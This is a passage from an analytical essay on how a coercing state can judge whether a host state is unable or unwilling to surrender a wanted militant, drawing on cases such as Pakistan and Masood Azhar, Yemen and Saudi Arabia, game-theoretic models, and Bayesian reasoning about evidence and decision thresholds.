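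The spokesperson may have meant only that some detail was wrong, or may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Kabul, which was mediating between Pakistan and the Pakistani Taliban. But an anonymous leak about a letter, followed by an official denial, looks more like an attempt to send FATF a message than an attempt to find Azhar. A formal request that the government publicly stood by would have been much stronger evidence that it believed its own account.

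Azhar's family offers another check. In May 2025 India bombed the headquarters of Jaish-e-Mohammed in the Pakistani city of Bahawalpur, and Azhar said that ten of his relatives and four of his aides had died. People likely to know how to reach him had therefore been living at a well-known address in Pakistan six years after he supposedly left. This doesn't show that he was there too, since he could have fled without them. But outsiders can reasonably ask whether Pakistani police had questioned them or monitored their calls, and what the police found.

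Pakistan offers a reward of seven million rupees for information leading to Masood Azhar's arrest. India calls it a gimmick, according to Hindustan Times' *Pak's bounty on Jaish chief Azhar 'gimmick', says MEA*. Reports disagree about whether the amount is new. ETV Bharat's *Pak Maintains 7-Million-Rupees Bounty On JeM Chief Masood Azhar* (2026) said in September that Pakistan had "maintained" the reward, while NDTV Profit's *Eye On FATF?* said it had gone up from five million and Mint's *Pakistan sets ₹7 million bounty on Masood Azhar ahead of FATF review* gave the old figure as two million. A sudden increase a few weeks before a FATF meeting would fit the pattern of acting to satisfy reviewers, whereas a reward left unchanged for years would not, though it would show very little effort.

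#### What FATF did next

FATF removed Pakistan from the grey list in October 2022. People who follow FATF's work told the Press Trust of India that FATF's regional partner, the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering, was to keep reviewing several points, including Pakistan's efforts to arrest Azhar. They also said Pakistan had backslid since October 2022. The sources are unnamed and India is a party to the dispute, so this is not an independent finding.

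FATF has been milder in public. In October 2025 its president said that countries that had left the grey list were not "bulletproof" against criminals and should keep up their efforts, according to The Hans India's *FATF warns Pakistan, says exit from 'greylist' not gives it immunity*. Pakistan was not on the list after the February 2026 meeting, according to Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list*. After the latest meeting, which ended on 30 October 2026, The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reported that FATF had taken four countries off the list. It mentioned no decision to put Pakistan back on.

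FATF judges how well a country controls terrorist finance, not whether it can find a particular man, and Pakistan could improve its courts and banking rules while Azhar stayed free. He was still missing after four years of the same pressure that led to Mir's arrest. Either he was out of reach in Afghanistan, or at least some of Pakistan's leaders valued him more than Mir. Mir's case favours the second explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because Pakistan has not had to prove that Azhar left. The Asia/Pacific Group could ask Pakistan for evidence that he crossed the border in May 2019 and for a copy of any request it sent to Kabul.

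## Asking what the host gains by claiming inability

Raids, arrests and searches may not show whether a host is unable or unwilling to hand over a wanted man, as in Masood Azhar's case. A coercer can still ask what the host gains by leaving him alone and claiming it has no choice.

A host's motive to lie does not prove that it is lying, as the Taliban's case showed. But some hosts benefit far more than others from a threat that never ends, and outsiders can often identify those hosts before they claim inability.

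### Why pressure fails on weak regimes

In *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili, Triadic Coercion*, an interview about their book, Pearlman and Atzili say that military pressure works only on strong host regimes. They use "strong" to mean cohesive and capable, not equipped with a large army. A regime needs cohesion so that its leaders can agree that avoiding the coercer's attacks is in the national interest. It also needs capacity, which means officials who can design measures against the group and enough authority at home to carry them out when they are unpopular.

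Pearlman and Atzili use Egypt as an example of both failed and successful pressure on a host state. After 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, sometimes attacking soldiers or civilians, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. The retaliation achieved nothing under King Farouk or in the first years after the Free Officers overthrew him. According to Pearlman and Atzili, both governments already wanted to stop the attacks but lacked the policing power and the authority in the Gaza Strip to do so.

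The same pressure worked after the Suez War of 1956. Gamal Abdel Nasser's political victory in the war and his domestic reforms strengthened his regime. Egypt took measures along the border, especially around Gaza, that prevented attacks from its territory.

Comparing Egypt at different times is better than comparing it with Lebanon, because the border and the coercer stayed the same. But Nasser's motives changed along with his strength. As Pearlman and Atzili acknowledge, the war had shown him that he could not win a confrontation with Israel, so he had more reason to avoid one. Their explanation therefore depends on showing that the earlier governments were really trying. Good evidence would be orders that the police in Gaza received but failed to carry out.

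Syria failed for a different reason. *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"* (Pearlman 2019) describes how the Baath Party took power there in 1963, after a decade of coups and short-lived governments. Rival Baath leaders then gave Palestinian guerrillas more support and freedom than they had ever had. Israel's heavy strikes did not stop this, because the divisions that had led Syria to help the guerrillas also kept it from restraining them. A Syrian leader who said his government could not stop the guerrillas might have been right, even if his own faction was helping them.

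Pearlman and Atzili write in their *Preface and Acknowledgments* that a regime's concern for political survival usually explained its dealings with armed groups better than its professed commitment to armed struggle did. A coercer trying to understand what a host gains should therefore look at what the harbored actor does for particular leaders.

Coercing states do not always ask whether the host is able to comply. *Re-conceptualizing Triangular Coercion in International Relations* (Sobelman, 2022) examines Israel's failure in the 1990s to make Lebanon rein in Hezbollah. In August 2006, the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in stages until its government took responsibility. When a minister asked whether that government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly replied, "That is not my business." The 2006 war killed 165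 Israelis, whereas Hezbollah had killed about four a year over the previous six years.

### Measuring strength before the outcome

A coercer can use this argument only if it can tell how strong a regime is before it knows whether the regime complied. Otherwise anyone can explain a failure by calling the regime weak and a success by calling it strong.

Pearlman and Atzili's *Triadic Coercion* (2018) focuses on Israel, but it briefly covers India's dealings with Pakistan over Kashmiri separatists, and Turkey's with Iraq, Syria and Iran over the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a Kurdish armed group. In a comment on the publisher's page for the book, Shibley Telhami notes that Israel uses the strategy far more than either country, despite mixed results. Pearlman and Atzili attribute this to strategic culture, meaning beliefs and habits that make force seem the right response whether or not it works.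 If they are right, a coercer's decision to punish a host is poor evidence that the host could have complied.

A review in South Asian Voices tests the argument on two further Indian cases. In the 1980s Pakistan's intelligence service gave some support to Sikh separatists in Indian Punjab. India responded with covert attacks inside Pakistan, and the heads of the two intelligence services agreed to stop. The reviewer calls Pakistan's ruler, General Zia-ul-Haq, strong partly because a declassified CIA study found his opponents disorganised and the army firmly behind him. This is a sound measure of strength because it does not depend on how Zia responded to India.

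Pearlman and Atzili's treatment of later Pakistani governments is less convincing. The reviewer reports that they attribute the failure of Indian pressure in 2001 and 2008 to the regime's weakness, citing its intelligence agencies' continued help for militants whom the state had banned. But a cohesive government could also have banned the militants in public and helped them in private, so this help doesn't by itself show that the regime was weak.

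The other case is Bhutan, where Indian insurgents moved in the 1990s. The government ignored them, though it probably could not have forced them out. In December 2003 it drove them out in its first military operation in 140 years, with logistical and medical help from India. The reviewer says that Bhutan had by then strengthened its army and built the political resolve to attack. But if strength includes resolve, any government that acts is strong by definition.

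Bhutan may not be an example of the strategy. The book's definition, quoted in English's (2019) review *Triadic Coercion*, requires "military threats or strikes", whereas India relied mostly on diplomatic pressure and Bhutan's economic dependence on India.

Outsiders can measure a host's capacity fairly well in advance by checking whether it collects taxes and keeps police in the area where the actor lives. Cohesion is harder to measure. Frequent coups, as in Syria in the 1950s, are a sign that a regime lacks it, and outsiders can also check whether officials obey unpopular orders on unrelated matters. The coercer should leave the host's record of dealing with the wanted actor out of the measurement, because that record is what the coercer is trying to explain.

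### Aid that ends with the threat

A host that could act against a threat may still benefit from letting it persist. Bapat's *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (2011) models this as a game between the United States, a host government and a terrorist group on its soil. The United States first decides how much military aid to give. The host then negotiates with the group, defends itself or attacks, and aid improves its chances in both kinds of fighting. If the host and the group settle, the United States decides whether to continue the aid. The game repeats until the host destroys the group, settles with it or collapses.

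The host wants to survive and to keep receiving aid. The United States would like the group gone, but it also gains if the aid keeps the host in power and stops it from making a deal with the group. Since both a victory and a settlement can end the payments, the host has a reason to keep fighting without winning. The United States may knowingly tolerate this, so a donor that keeps paying does not necessarily believe the host's excuses.

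To illustrate the incentive with invented figures, suppose a group does $60 million of damage a year to a host that receives $100 million a year in aid to fight it. If the aid ends when the host defeats the group, winning leaves the host $40 million a year worse off. If half the aid continued after victory, the host would save $60 million a year and lose $50 million, so it would have a small financial incentive to win.

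Bapat tested the model on terrorist groups from 1997 to 2006. American military aid to the host was associated with a 59 per cent increase in a group's survival, and the increase was 83 per cent where the host's foreign policy was close to Washington's. Donors may send more aid where groups are hardest to defeat, which would produce the same pattern. Bapat tried to isolate the effect of aid by using the host's population and type of government, but both can affect a group's survival directly. His figures are better evidence that aid often fails than that hosts deliberately prolong the fighting.

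#### Which hosts are most tempted

A host is most tempted to claim inability when it fears something else more than it fears the group. Boutton (2015), in *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket*, reports that American security aid was associated with significant increases in anti-American terrorism in countries with a rival state and in countries under a dictator who rules through personal patronage and fears a coup. Such governments can spend the aid on protection against their rival or on paying off competitors at home.

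Boutton suggests that Pakistan kept groups such as the Haqqani network as insurance because it feared facing India without American support. Ijaz offers some evidence on the other side in a working paper on military aid and political violence in Pakistan, which reports that incidents and deaths both fell, and fell more in districts near a military headquarters. The two accounts are compatible, because an army can use aid to make the districts around its bases safer while a group it finds useful survives elsewhere. Bapat also measured whether groups survived, not how many people they killed.

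According to Boutton, Yemen's President Saleh probably learned from American aid cuts in 2005 that without al-Qaeda his country was just another poor one. After al-Qaeda's attempts to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official said that "the planned attacks were a blessing for us" because they had alarmed the West. Boutton thinks Yemen's prison escapes and Saleh's amnesties for al-Qaeda leaders were partly a way to obtain security assistance.

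The dates only partly fit this explanation. The tunnel escape in Sanaa was in February 2006, soon after the cuts, but the Aden escape was in 2003, before them. Leniency could also cost Saleh money, since the United States suspended an aid package in 2007 over the release of Jamal al-Badawi. The official's remark shows that Yemen's government noticed the benefits of being under threat, but not that it let prisoners go to obtain them.

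### Hiding support behind weakness

A government that secretly helps an armed group has another reason to plead weakness: to avoid punishment. In *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues model a government that suffers terrorist attacks from a foreign country and must decide whether to impose sanctions. It does not know whether the foreign state secretly backs the group or opposes it but cannot stop it.

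In the model, the group has a chance *p* of forcing the political change it wants. The foreign state's capacity, *b*, runs from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a very strong one. A state that secretly backs the group raises its chance to *bp*, while a state that opposes the group lowers it to *p*/*b*. Sanctions weaken either kind of state, which cuts a backed group's chance to (*b* − 1)*p* but raises an opposed group's chance to *p*/(*b* − 1).

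The paper's illustration uses 30 per cent for *p*. With that value and a *b* of 1.5, for a state of middling capacity, sanctions on a secret backer cut the group's chance of success from 45 to 15 per cent, while sanctions on an honest but struggling government raise it from 20 to 60 per cent.

The government that imposes sanctions also loses trade. In the paper's illustration, this loss hurts it as much as a rise of 27 percentage points in the group's chance of success. Punishing a real backer therefore leaves it only 3 points better off, while punishing an honest government by mistake leaves it 67 points worse off. Sanctions are worthwhile only if it is about 96 per cent sure that it is facing a secret backer. If trade did not matter, 57 per cent would be enough. Other assumptions would give other thresholds, but the example shows how much a secret backer gains by creating even a little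 doubt.

The model predicts that states of moderate capacity gain the most from pretending to be weak. Very weak states can add so little to a group's strength that backing it is not worthwhile. Very strong states can hardly claim to be weak, but their trade is too valuable for other states to cut off. Bapat and colleagues place Yemen near the weak end, Saudi Arabia near the strong end and Pakistan in between.

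They tested the model on American sanctions against 85 countries from 1970 to 2005. The United States was most likely to impose sanctions on states of middling capacity, and the number of attacks on American interests in a country made no significant difference. Three of their four measures of capacity clearly supported the model. But they counted sanctions imposed for any stated reason, including some against Syria over drug trafficking. The results also cannot show which governments were pretending, because they describe only what the United States did.

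A coercer can largely believe a very weak state that says it is unable to comply, but should check a middling state's claim more carefully. Overall capacity can be a misleading guide, though, because a rich government may lack the means for a particular task.

### Choosing to stay weak

Before September 2001, private Saudi donors were an important source of money for al-Qaeda. Saudi Arabia had no system of financial regulation and did not supervise its charities. Because it did not tax its citizens, it often lacked the basic financial records that investigators would have needed. If the Americans had demanded that the Saudi government stop the money at once, it could truthfully have said that it did not know how.

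In *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) holds some governments responsible even when they cannot stop a terrorist group. He calls a regime a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets such a group raise money, recruit or take refuge on its territory, without helping the group itself. The regime must also be able to stop this, or have "chosen not to develop this capacity". Governments that try and fail do not count, nor do those unaware of the support.

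The Saudi royal family had several reasons not to build that capacity. Many Saudis saw the foreign wars that Islamists were fighting as legitimate struggles, and almost half of those polled in early 2004 approved of bin Laden's sermons and rhetoric. The government believed it had already eliminated al-Qaeda inside the kingdom, and it may also have feared that a confrontation would provoke attacks. One critic of the regime claims two ministers paid bin Laden to leave the kingdom alone, but Byman notes that those who make such claims give almost no specifics.

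Saudi policy changed somewhat after September 2001, under American pressure, and much more after al-Qaeda killed 34 people in the kingdom in May 2003. The government tightened its control of money transfers, restricted charitable donations abroad, and published the names and photographs of its most wanted suspects. It managed this once its own survival was at stake, so much of its earlier incapacity was probably unwillingness. Some of it was real, though, because in 2005 the supervision of charities was still incomplete and the kingdom still needed American training.

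A host can therefore be unable to act today because of choices its leaders made years ago. The coercer should ask when the leaders learned of the gap in capacity and what they did about it, as well as whether the host could comply if it tried. But the answer affects blame more than the choice of remedy, since threats cannot quickly fix a shortage of financial investigators.

### Help or penalties

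In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, Byman (2005) recommends training and equipment over military strikes, at least for regimes that want to change. He would keep economic penalties in reserve, starting with symbolic ones that embarrass the government. Bapat's model points to a danger in this advice, because help that depends on the threat gives the host a reason to preserve the threat. It can also be hard to tell a regime that wants to change from one that only wants the equipment.

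Boutton suggests reconciling them by basing aid on the effort a host has already made instead of on how much terrorism it suffers. He contrasts Yemen with Indonesia, which received American help after the Bali bombing of 2002 and virtually eliminated the transnational terrorist threat from its territory. Indonesia's government was democratic, so it had to provide public benefits and win votes. But the two countries differ in many other ways, so the contrast does not show that democracy made the aid work.

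Effort is also easier to fake than results. After Yemen's failed raid in Marib, for example, Saleh's intentions were still open to argument. Rewarding only results would avoid this problem, but it would punish a weak host for failing to do what it could not. A better arrangement rewards small steps that even a weak host can take, such as approving visas for foreign investigators.

### Gains and costs to establish

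Before weighing a claim of inability, a coercer should try to find out:

- how much money, equipment and diplomatic attention the host receives because the actor is still at large, and how much of it would stop if he were gone
- what the actor does for the host or for one faction in it, such as supplying fighters or putting pressure on a neighbouring state
- how much harm the actor does to the host, and whether the leaders suffer it themselves
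- what the leaders would lose by acting, whether through public anger, a rival's challenge or the actor's revenge
- when the leaders learned that they lacked the means to act, what those means would have cost, and whether they tried to acquire them
- what the host loses by admitting weakness, since the plea may spare it sanctions but may also frighten investors or bring foreign forces onto its territory.

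## Putting the evidence together

Once a coercer has worked out what a host gains by pleading weakness, it has a first guess about whether the plea is true. It still has to combine that guess with what it learns from refused offers, failed raids and arrests. The checks used in the cases so far fit into one procedure:

1. Name the step that fails. Ask the host which of the five steps, from finding the actor to staying in power afterwards, it cannot complete. If the host won't say, the coercer has no definite claim to test.
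2. Write down what each explanation predicts. The explanations should include inability, political inability, pretense and a divided state, and the coercer should finish the list before it sees any results.
3. Run the cheapest test that separates the explanations. The cost includes anything the coercer might lose, such as its own chance of catching the target.
4. Update, which means changing the estimated probability of each explanation by as much as the result warrants.
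5. Repeat with the next test. If the host changes its excuse, as the Taliban did within days in September 2001, go back to naming the step. Keep the probabilities reached so far, and treat the change of excuse as evidence too.

A diagnostic test is a request, offer or observation whose outcome is more likely if the host really cannot surrender the actor than if it is pretending, or the reverse. Angry denials are not diagnostic, because honest and dishonest hosts both issue them. Neither is a demand that no host could meet, such as an arrest within two days in a province where the government has no police.

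A good test can also support the host's claim that it cannot surrender the actor. *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a paper on how analysts should choose what to find out next, notes that evidence can be valuable whether it supports or disproves a hypothesis. A coercer that looks only for proof that the host is lying will tend to choose tests that an honest but weak host would also fail.

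| Test | What to expect if the host is unable | What to expect if the host is pretending | How the host can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer help with the step that fails | It accepts, even if the helpers will see how hard its forces try | It asks for money or weapons it can use elsewhere and turns down help that would expose its efforts | Accept in principle, then delay visas or keep the helpers in an office |
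| Share the target's location and watch the place | The target stays until troops approach, or the host quickly explains why it cannot get there | The target leaves soon after officials learn the location | Give up a minor target and warn the important ones, or blame the leak on junior officers |
| Compare with other arrests | It fails about as often against equally difficult targets that it has no reason to protect | It catches those targets and misses the ones it finds useful | Arrest a few people before a review and release them afterwards |
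| Ask it to invite observers | It lets them choose where to go, at short notice, unless the place is too dangerous | It refuses, or offers a guided tour | Move the target during the visit, or cite a danger that observers cannot check |
| Intercept communications | Officials ask one another where the target is and complain about failed searches | Officials discuss protecting him, or nobody ever orders a search | Stage conversations on lines that foreigners probably tap, and give the real orders in person |

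The tests have different risks and limits. Offering investigators risks little, so it is usually a sensible first test. Sharing a location may let the target escape, so the coercer should use targets it is willing to lose, as the Americans did with the bomb workshops in Pakistan in 2011. Intercepting the host's communications doesn't alert it, but the coercer must already have access to them and may be unable to show the results to anyone else.

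Somalia passed a demanding version of the offer-of-help test when it consented to Resolution 1816, which let foreign navies chase pirates in its waters. Most results are less clear, partly because a host that knows what evidence the coercer is looking for can stage it. *Review of human decision-making during computer security incident analysis* (2019) reports that the standard training text for CIA analysts already covers how to judge whether someone has planted evidence to deceive them.

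### How far a result should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the size of the update. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of inability are the probability that the host is unable divided by the probability that it is pretending, so even odds are 1 and a probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

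The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the host is unable, divided by its probability if the host is pretending. A ratio above 1 favours inability, and one below 1 favours pretense. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real country. A coercer starts with even odds. The host then refuses an offer of help, a target disappears before a raid, and the coercer learns that the host has arrested men similar to the one it says it cannot catch.

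| Evidence | Probability if unable | Probability if pretending | Likelihood ratio | Probability of inability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host refuses help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 27% |
| Target gone before the raid | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 11% |
| Host has arrested similar men | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.429 | 5% |

None of the three pieces of evidence is close to proof on its own. For example, a host that is really unable to surrender the actor would still refuse help three times in ten. But multiplying the three likelihood ratios gives odds of about 0.054, so the probability of inability falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

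Many people find this easier to follow with whole numbers. If 1,000 hosts claim inability, 500 might be unable and 500 pretending. Of the 500 unable hosts, 150 refuse help, the target disappears in 30 of those cases, and 9 of those 30 hosts have arrested similar men. For the 500 pretending hosts, the corresponding numbers are 400, 240 and 168. That leaves 177 hosts that match the evidence, and only 9 of them are unable. In *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, at most 13 per cent of participants solved problems with two test results when the information came as probabilities. Participants did much better with counts, especially when a tree diagram showed how the groups divided.

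The answer depends on the coercer's figures, which will usually be guesses. Yemen's President Saleh, for instance, had domestic reasons to keep American soldiers out of sight even if he wanted their targets caught. If we assume an unable host would refuse this kind of help six times in ten instead of three, the final probability doubles to about 10 per cent. A coercer should try several plausible values and check whether its conclusion changes.

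The same arithmetic shows how gaming weakens a test. With the figures above, an unable host accepts help with probability 0.7 and a pretending host with probability 0.2, so acceptance is 3.5 times as likely from an unable host. But if a pretending host realizes that it can accept and then delay the helpers' visas, it may accept half the time. The ratio then drops to 1.4, and the coercer learns little from acceptance until the helpers are at work.

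### Counting linked evidence twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the host is unable or pretending, seeing one piece doesn't make the others more or less likely.

In the example, the leak and the selective arrests may have the same cause. If some officers in a divided security service sympathise with one armed group, they may warn it before raids and also steer the police towards other groups. A coercer that has already seen the selective arrests should then find the leak less surprising, and change its estimate less, than if the two were unrelated.

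If the leak adds no information to the refusal of help and the arrests, the coercer should leave it out. Those two alone give odds of about 0.16, or a probability of inability of about 14 per cent, nearly three times the earlier figure. Linked evidence usually adds some information, so the best estimate probably lies between 5 and 14 per cent.

People often see that evidence is linked but fail to allow for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case, each with reports from two investigators who agreed. In only one case had the second investigator read the first report before writing his own. When asked, participants recognised that this made the second report more dependent on the first. But on average, it made no significant difference to their estimates of the probability of a tumour or of guilt.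 The sample was small, and participants who saw a strong link did treat the second report as more redundant.

The same mistake can make a poorly supported claim look like common knowledge. In four experiments, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019, *The Illusion of Consensus*) found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement came from one primary source or several independent ones. A coercer can easily make this mistake when a dozen newspapers repeat one unnamed official's remark. It should trace each report to whoever first had the information and count reports that lead to the same person as one.

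### The starting estimate

If the coercer initially thinks inability is 80 per cent likely instead of 50, perhaps because the host barely governs the province where the actor lives, the refusal of help and the selective arrests lower that probability to about 39 per cent, compared with 14 per cent from even odds. Of the 1,000 hosts, 800 are now unable and 200 are pretending. Among them, 72 unable hosts and 112 pretending ones both refuse help and make selective arrests.

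So two analysts can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree a good deal about the host, because they started from different estimates. Arguing more about the raid or the offer of help will not settle this. They should compare the reasons for their starting estimates, such as how strong they think the host is and what they think it gains from the threat.

The coercer should also keep the reasons for its starting estimate separate from its tests. If it suspects a host from the start because the host arrests only some wanted men, it shouldn't count that pattern again when it tests the suspicion.

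### Other ways to go wrong

Probabilities estimated after the outcome is known are unreliable, because the outcome makes earlier signs look more obvious than they were. After bin Laden's death, for example, the high walls of his house in Abbottabad looked like a clue that any policeman should have understood. To judge how strong that clue was beforehand, an investigator would have to ask how many other houses in Pakistan had high walls and owners who kept to themselves. The coercer can reduce this problem by writing down its predictions before a test, so that it can later check what it expected. When reviewing an old case, it can ask someone who doesn't know the outcome to estimate the probabilities.

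Another error is to treat the state as a single actor. The worked example includes only two explanations, that the host is unable or that it is pretending, so any evidence against inability counts as evidence that the leaders are lying. Suppose we add a divided state as a third explanation and give all three equal starting probabilities. Suppose also that a divided state would refuse help with probability 0.5, and that the leak and the selective arrests would each have probability 0.7 in such a state. After all three pieces of evidence, pretense has a probability of about 56 per cent, a divided state 41 per cent and inability 3 per cent.

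These figures are also invented, but they show how much the choice of explanations matters. The coercer would have been 95 per cent sure that the leaders were lying if it had considered only two explanations, but with three, lying is only slightly more likely than not. Listing the divided state separately also removes much of the double counting, because the suspected common cause of the leak and the arrests is no longer part of the other two explanations.

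The last error is to treat a lack of proof that officials knew something as proof that they did not. A lack of proof is stronger evidence of ignorance when proof would have been likely to turn up if they had known. Suppose that, if Pakistan's leaders had been hiding bin Laden, the papers American forces seized from his house would have had an even chance of showing some sign of it. Finding none would then be twice as likely if the leaders were ignorant, which would raise the probability of their ignorance from 50 to 67 per cent. But if a single officer had helped him, the papers might have had only a 5 per cent chance of revealing it. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that no officer had helped from 50 to only 51 per cent.

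### Whether structured methods help

Intelligence agencies have their own procedure for choosing between explanations, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and discards evidence that fits all of them. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, whereas most people favour the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items and lists future events that would show it was wrong.

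Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". That claim had some early support. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking intelligence analysis* (2006), Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper and found that it had a significant advantage.

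Later tests have mostly been disappointing. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether suspects in graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. The evidence came from a background check and two informants of varying reliability. Participants first assigned probabilities to phrases such as "highly likely", so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate what each person's own figures implied.

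Participants who used ACH were no more coherent than those who used no set method, and both groups changed their estimates too little in response to the evidence. These participants were not intelligence analysts, but Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which analysts told to use ACH were less coherent and slightly less accurate than other analysts. In another experiment, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency.

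ACH's scoring may be partly to blame, because it ignores how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in. Dhami (2019) points out that its results will differ from those of Bayes' rule when some explanations start out much likelier than others. In the example above, all the evidence counts against inability, so ACH would favour pretense whatever the coercer knew about the host beforehand. But if the coercer had initially put the probability of inability at 90 per cent, the refusal of help and the selective arrests would lower it only to 59 per cent.

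ACH also seems to do little about partisanship, which matters here because the analysts judging a host usually work for the coercer. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them which side had hired them. Those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the child's account than those working for the prosecution side. Using ACH made no significant difference. However, the comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, though less formally, and the study was too small to detect a slight benefit reliably.

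Some parts of ACH may still be worth keeping. Otzipka and Volbert review earlier studies in which ACH reduced confirmation bias among laypeople and helped participants judge which clues were informative, though other studies found no such benefits. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* suggests that ACH may work better with the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns.

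Agencies have often defended structured methods as at least better than nothing. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that this is probably wrong, and that agencies should test such methods in rigorous experiments before relying on them.

Training in the arithmetic has worked better. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, Mandel (2015) gave 43 Canadian trainees a short lesson in drawing trees of whole numbers, like the counts of imaginary hosts above. Before the lesson, 53 per cent consistently chose the explanation they had just rated as more probable, and afterwards 83 per cent did. The study had no comparison group, and the second test came immediately after the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice and some may not have lasted.

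The most encouraging result comes from software that has people map which facts influence which others, then does the calculation for them. *Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 teams using one such program with 58 people working alone with ordinary office software. The teams did much better on all three problems, one of which depended on linked evidence. But the researchers were testing their own program, and an independent trial ended early because too many volunteers dropped out. We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from the program and how much from working in a team.

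The problems in that experiment included the relevant probabilities. A coercer has to estimate them itself, and a program that multiplies correctly won't help much if the coercer has misjudged how often a host that can't surrender the actor would refuse help. The coercer can improve its estimates by asking several people to make them separately, including someone who knows the host well and someone with no stake in the outcome, and then asking them to explain the largest differences.

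## Choosing a response while doubt remains

After weighing the evidence, a coercer may still think there is a one-in-four chance that the host really cannot surrender the wanted actor. It has to choose a response anyway, even if it chooses to wait. Each of the other responses suits a different kind of host and goes wrong differently if the coercer has misjudged the host.

| Response | Host it suits | If the coercer is wrong |
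|---|---|---|
| Training and money | Unable but trying | A pretending host takes the money and has a reason to keep the threat alive |
| Joint operations | Willing but short of skill or intelligence | Someone warns the target, and the coercer's own people may be in danger |
| Strikes with open consent | Unable to reach the actor, with leaders who can afford to be seen helping | The leaders lose support at home and withdraw their consent, or they steer the strikes towards their own enemies |
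| Strikes with secret consent | Politically unable | The public finds out, and the leaders pay for both the strikes and the lie |
| Force without consent | Likely to refuse or to warn the actor | The coercer loses the trust of a host that would have agreed, and may end up fighting its army |
| Further penalties | Pretending or openly unwilling, and strong enough to comply | A weak host becomes weaker, and the actor safer |

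Training is slow, so it suits threats that are not urgent. Penalties work only if the host can comply, which is why Israel's pressure on weak neighbouring regimes failed. Force aimed at the actor can succeed whether the host is truly unable to surrender the actor or only pretending to be. The usual mistake is to use such force without consent when the host would have agreed to it.

Secret consent suits leaders who want the actor gone but fear their own public, as Yemen's President Saleh apparently did. The secret may not last, as Saleh found after the drone strike on al-Harithi. Secret consent also makes later evidence harder to interpret, because a host that has privately agreed to strikes may still protest in public, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the protest is sincere.

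Consent must also come from someone entitled to give it. In *Unwilling or Unable*, Deeks recommends getting express consent from the head of state or someone of similar rank. In a divided state, a colonel may agree to something that the president would forbid.

### A threshold for applying pressure

A simple rule can help a coercer choose between punishing a host and helping it. Let *p* be the probability that the host is unable to surrender the actor. Let *U* be how much worse it is to punish an unable host than to help it, and *H* how much worse it is to help a host that is pretending than to punish it.

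If the coercer punishes, it is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *U*. If it helps, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*. It should therefore punish only if

*p* < *H*/(*H* + *U*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *U* to *H*. If punishing an unable host is three times as bad as helping a pretender, *U* is 3, *H* is 1 and the threshold is 25 per cent. In the worked example, after the refusal of help and the selective arrests, a coercer that began with even odds put the probability that the host was unable at 14 per cent, and one that began at 80 per cent put it at 39 per cent. The first should apply pressure and the second should help, although they agree about all the evidence. Whether the leak counts as separate evidence makes no difference to the first coercer's choice, because the probability is below the threshold either way, at 5 or 14 per cent.

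The threshold can be much lower. In the sanctions model described earlier, it was about 4 per cent, so an estimate of 5 per cent would be too high to justify sanctions.

The rule is harder to apply to a divided state. With three explanations, the same illustrative evidence gave pretense a probability of 56 per cent, a divided state 41 per cent and inability 3 per cent. If punishing a divided state does as much damage as punishing an unable one, perhaps because it discredits the officials who want to cooperate, the coercer should add the last two probabilities, and the total of 44 per cent favours help. If punishment would instead strengthen those officials against their rivals, only the 3 per cent counts in favour of help, and the coercer should apply pressure. It therefore needs to find out how penalties would affect the struggle inside the government.

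#### What the rule leaves out

The rule allows only two responses, but a coercer can mix them. It might offer training while announcing penalties that will take effect if the host blocks foreign investigators. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coercer's loss from this mixture is 1 if the host is unable and 0.5 if it is pretending. The mixture is the best choice when the probability of inability is between 20 and 33 per cent. Pressure alone is better below that range, and help alone is better above it.

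A coercer can also leave part of the choice to the host. Deeks cites a press report that American officials repeatedly told Pakistan they would stop drone strikes on certain targets if Pakistan dealt with those targets itself. A host that can act can avoid the strikes by doing so. But if it does nothing, the coercer learns little about whether it was unable or unwilling.

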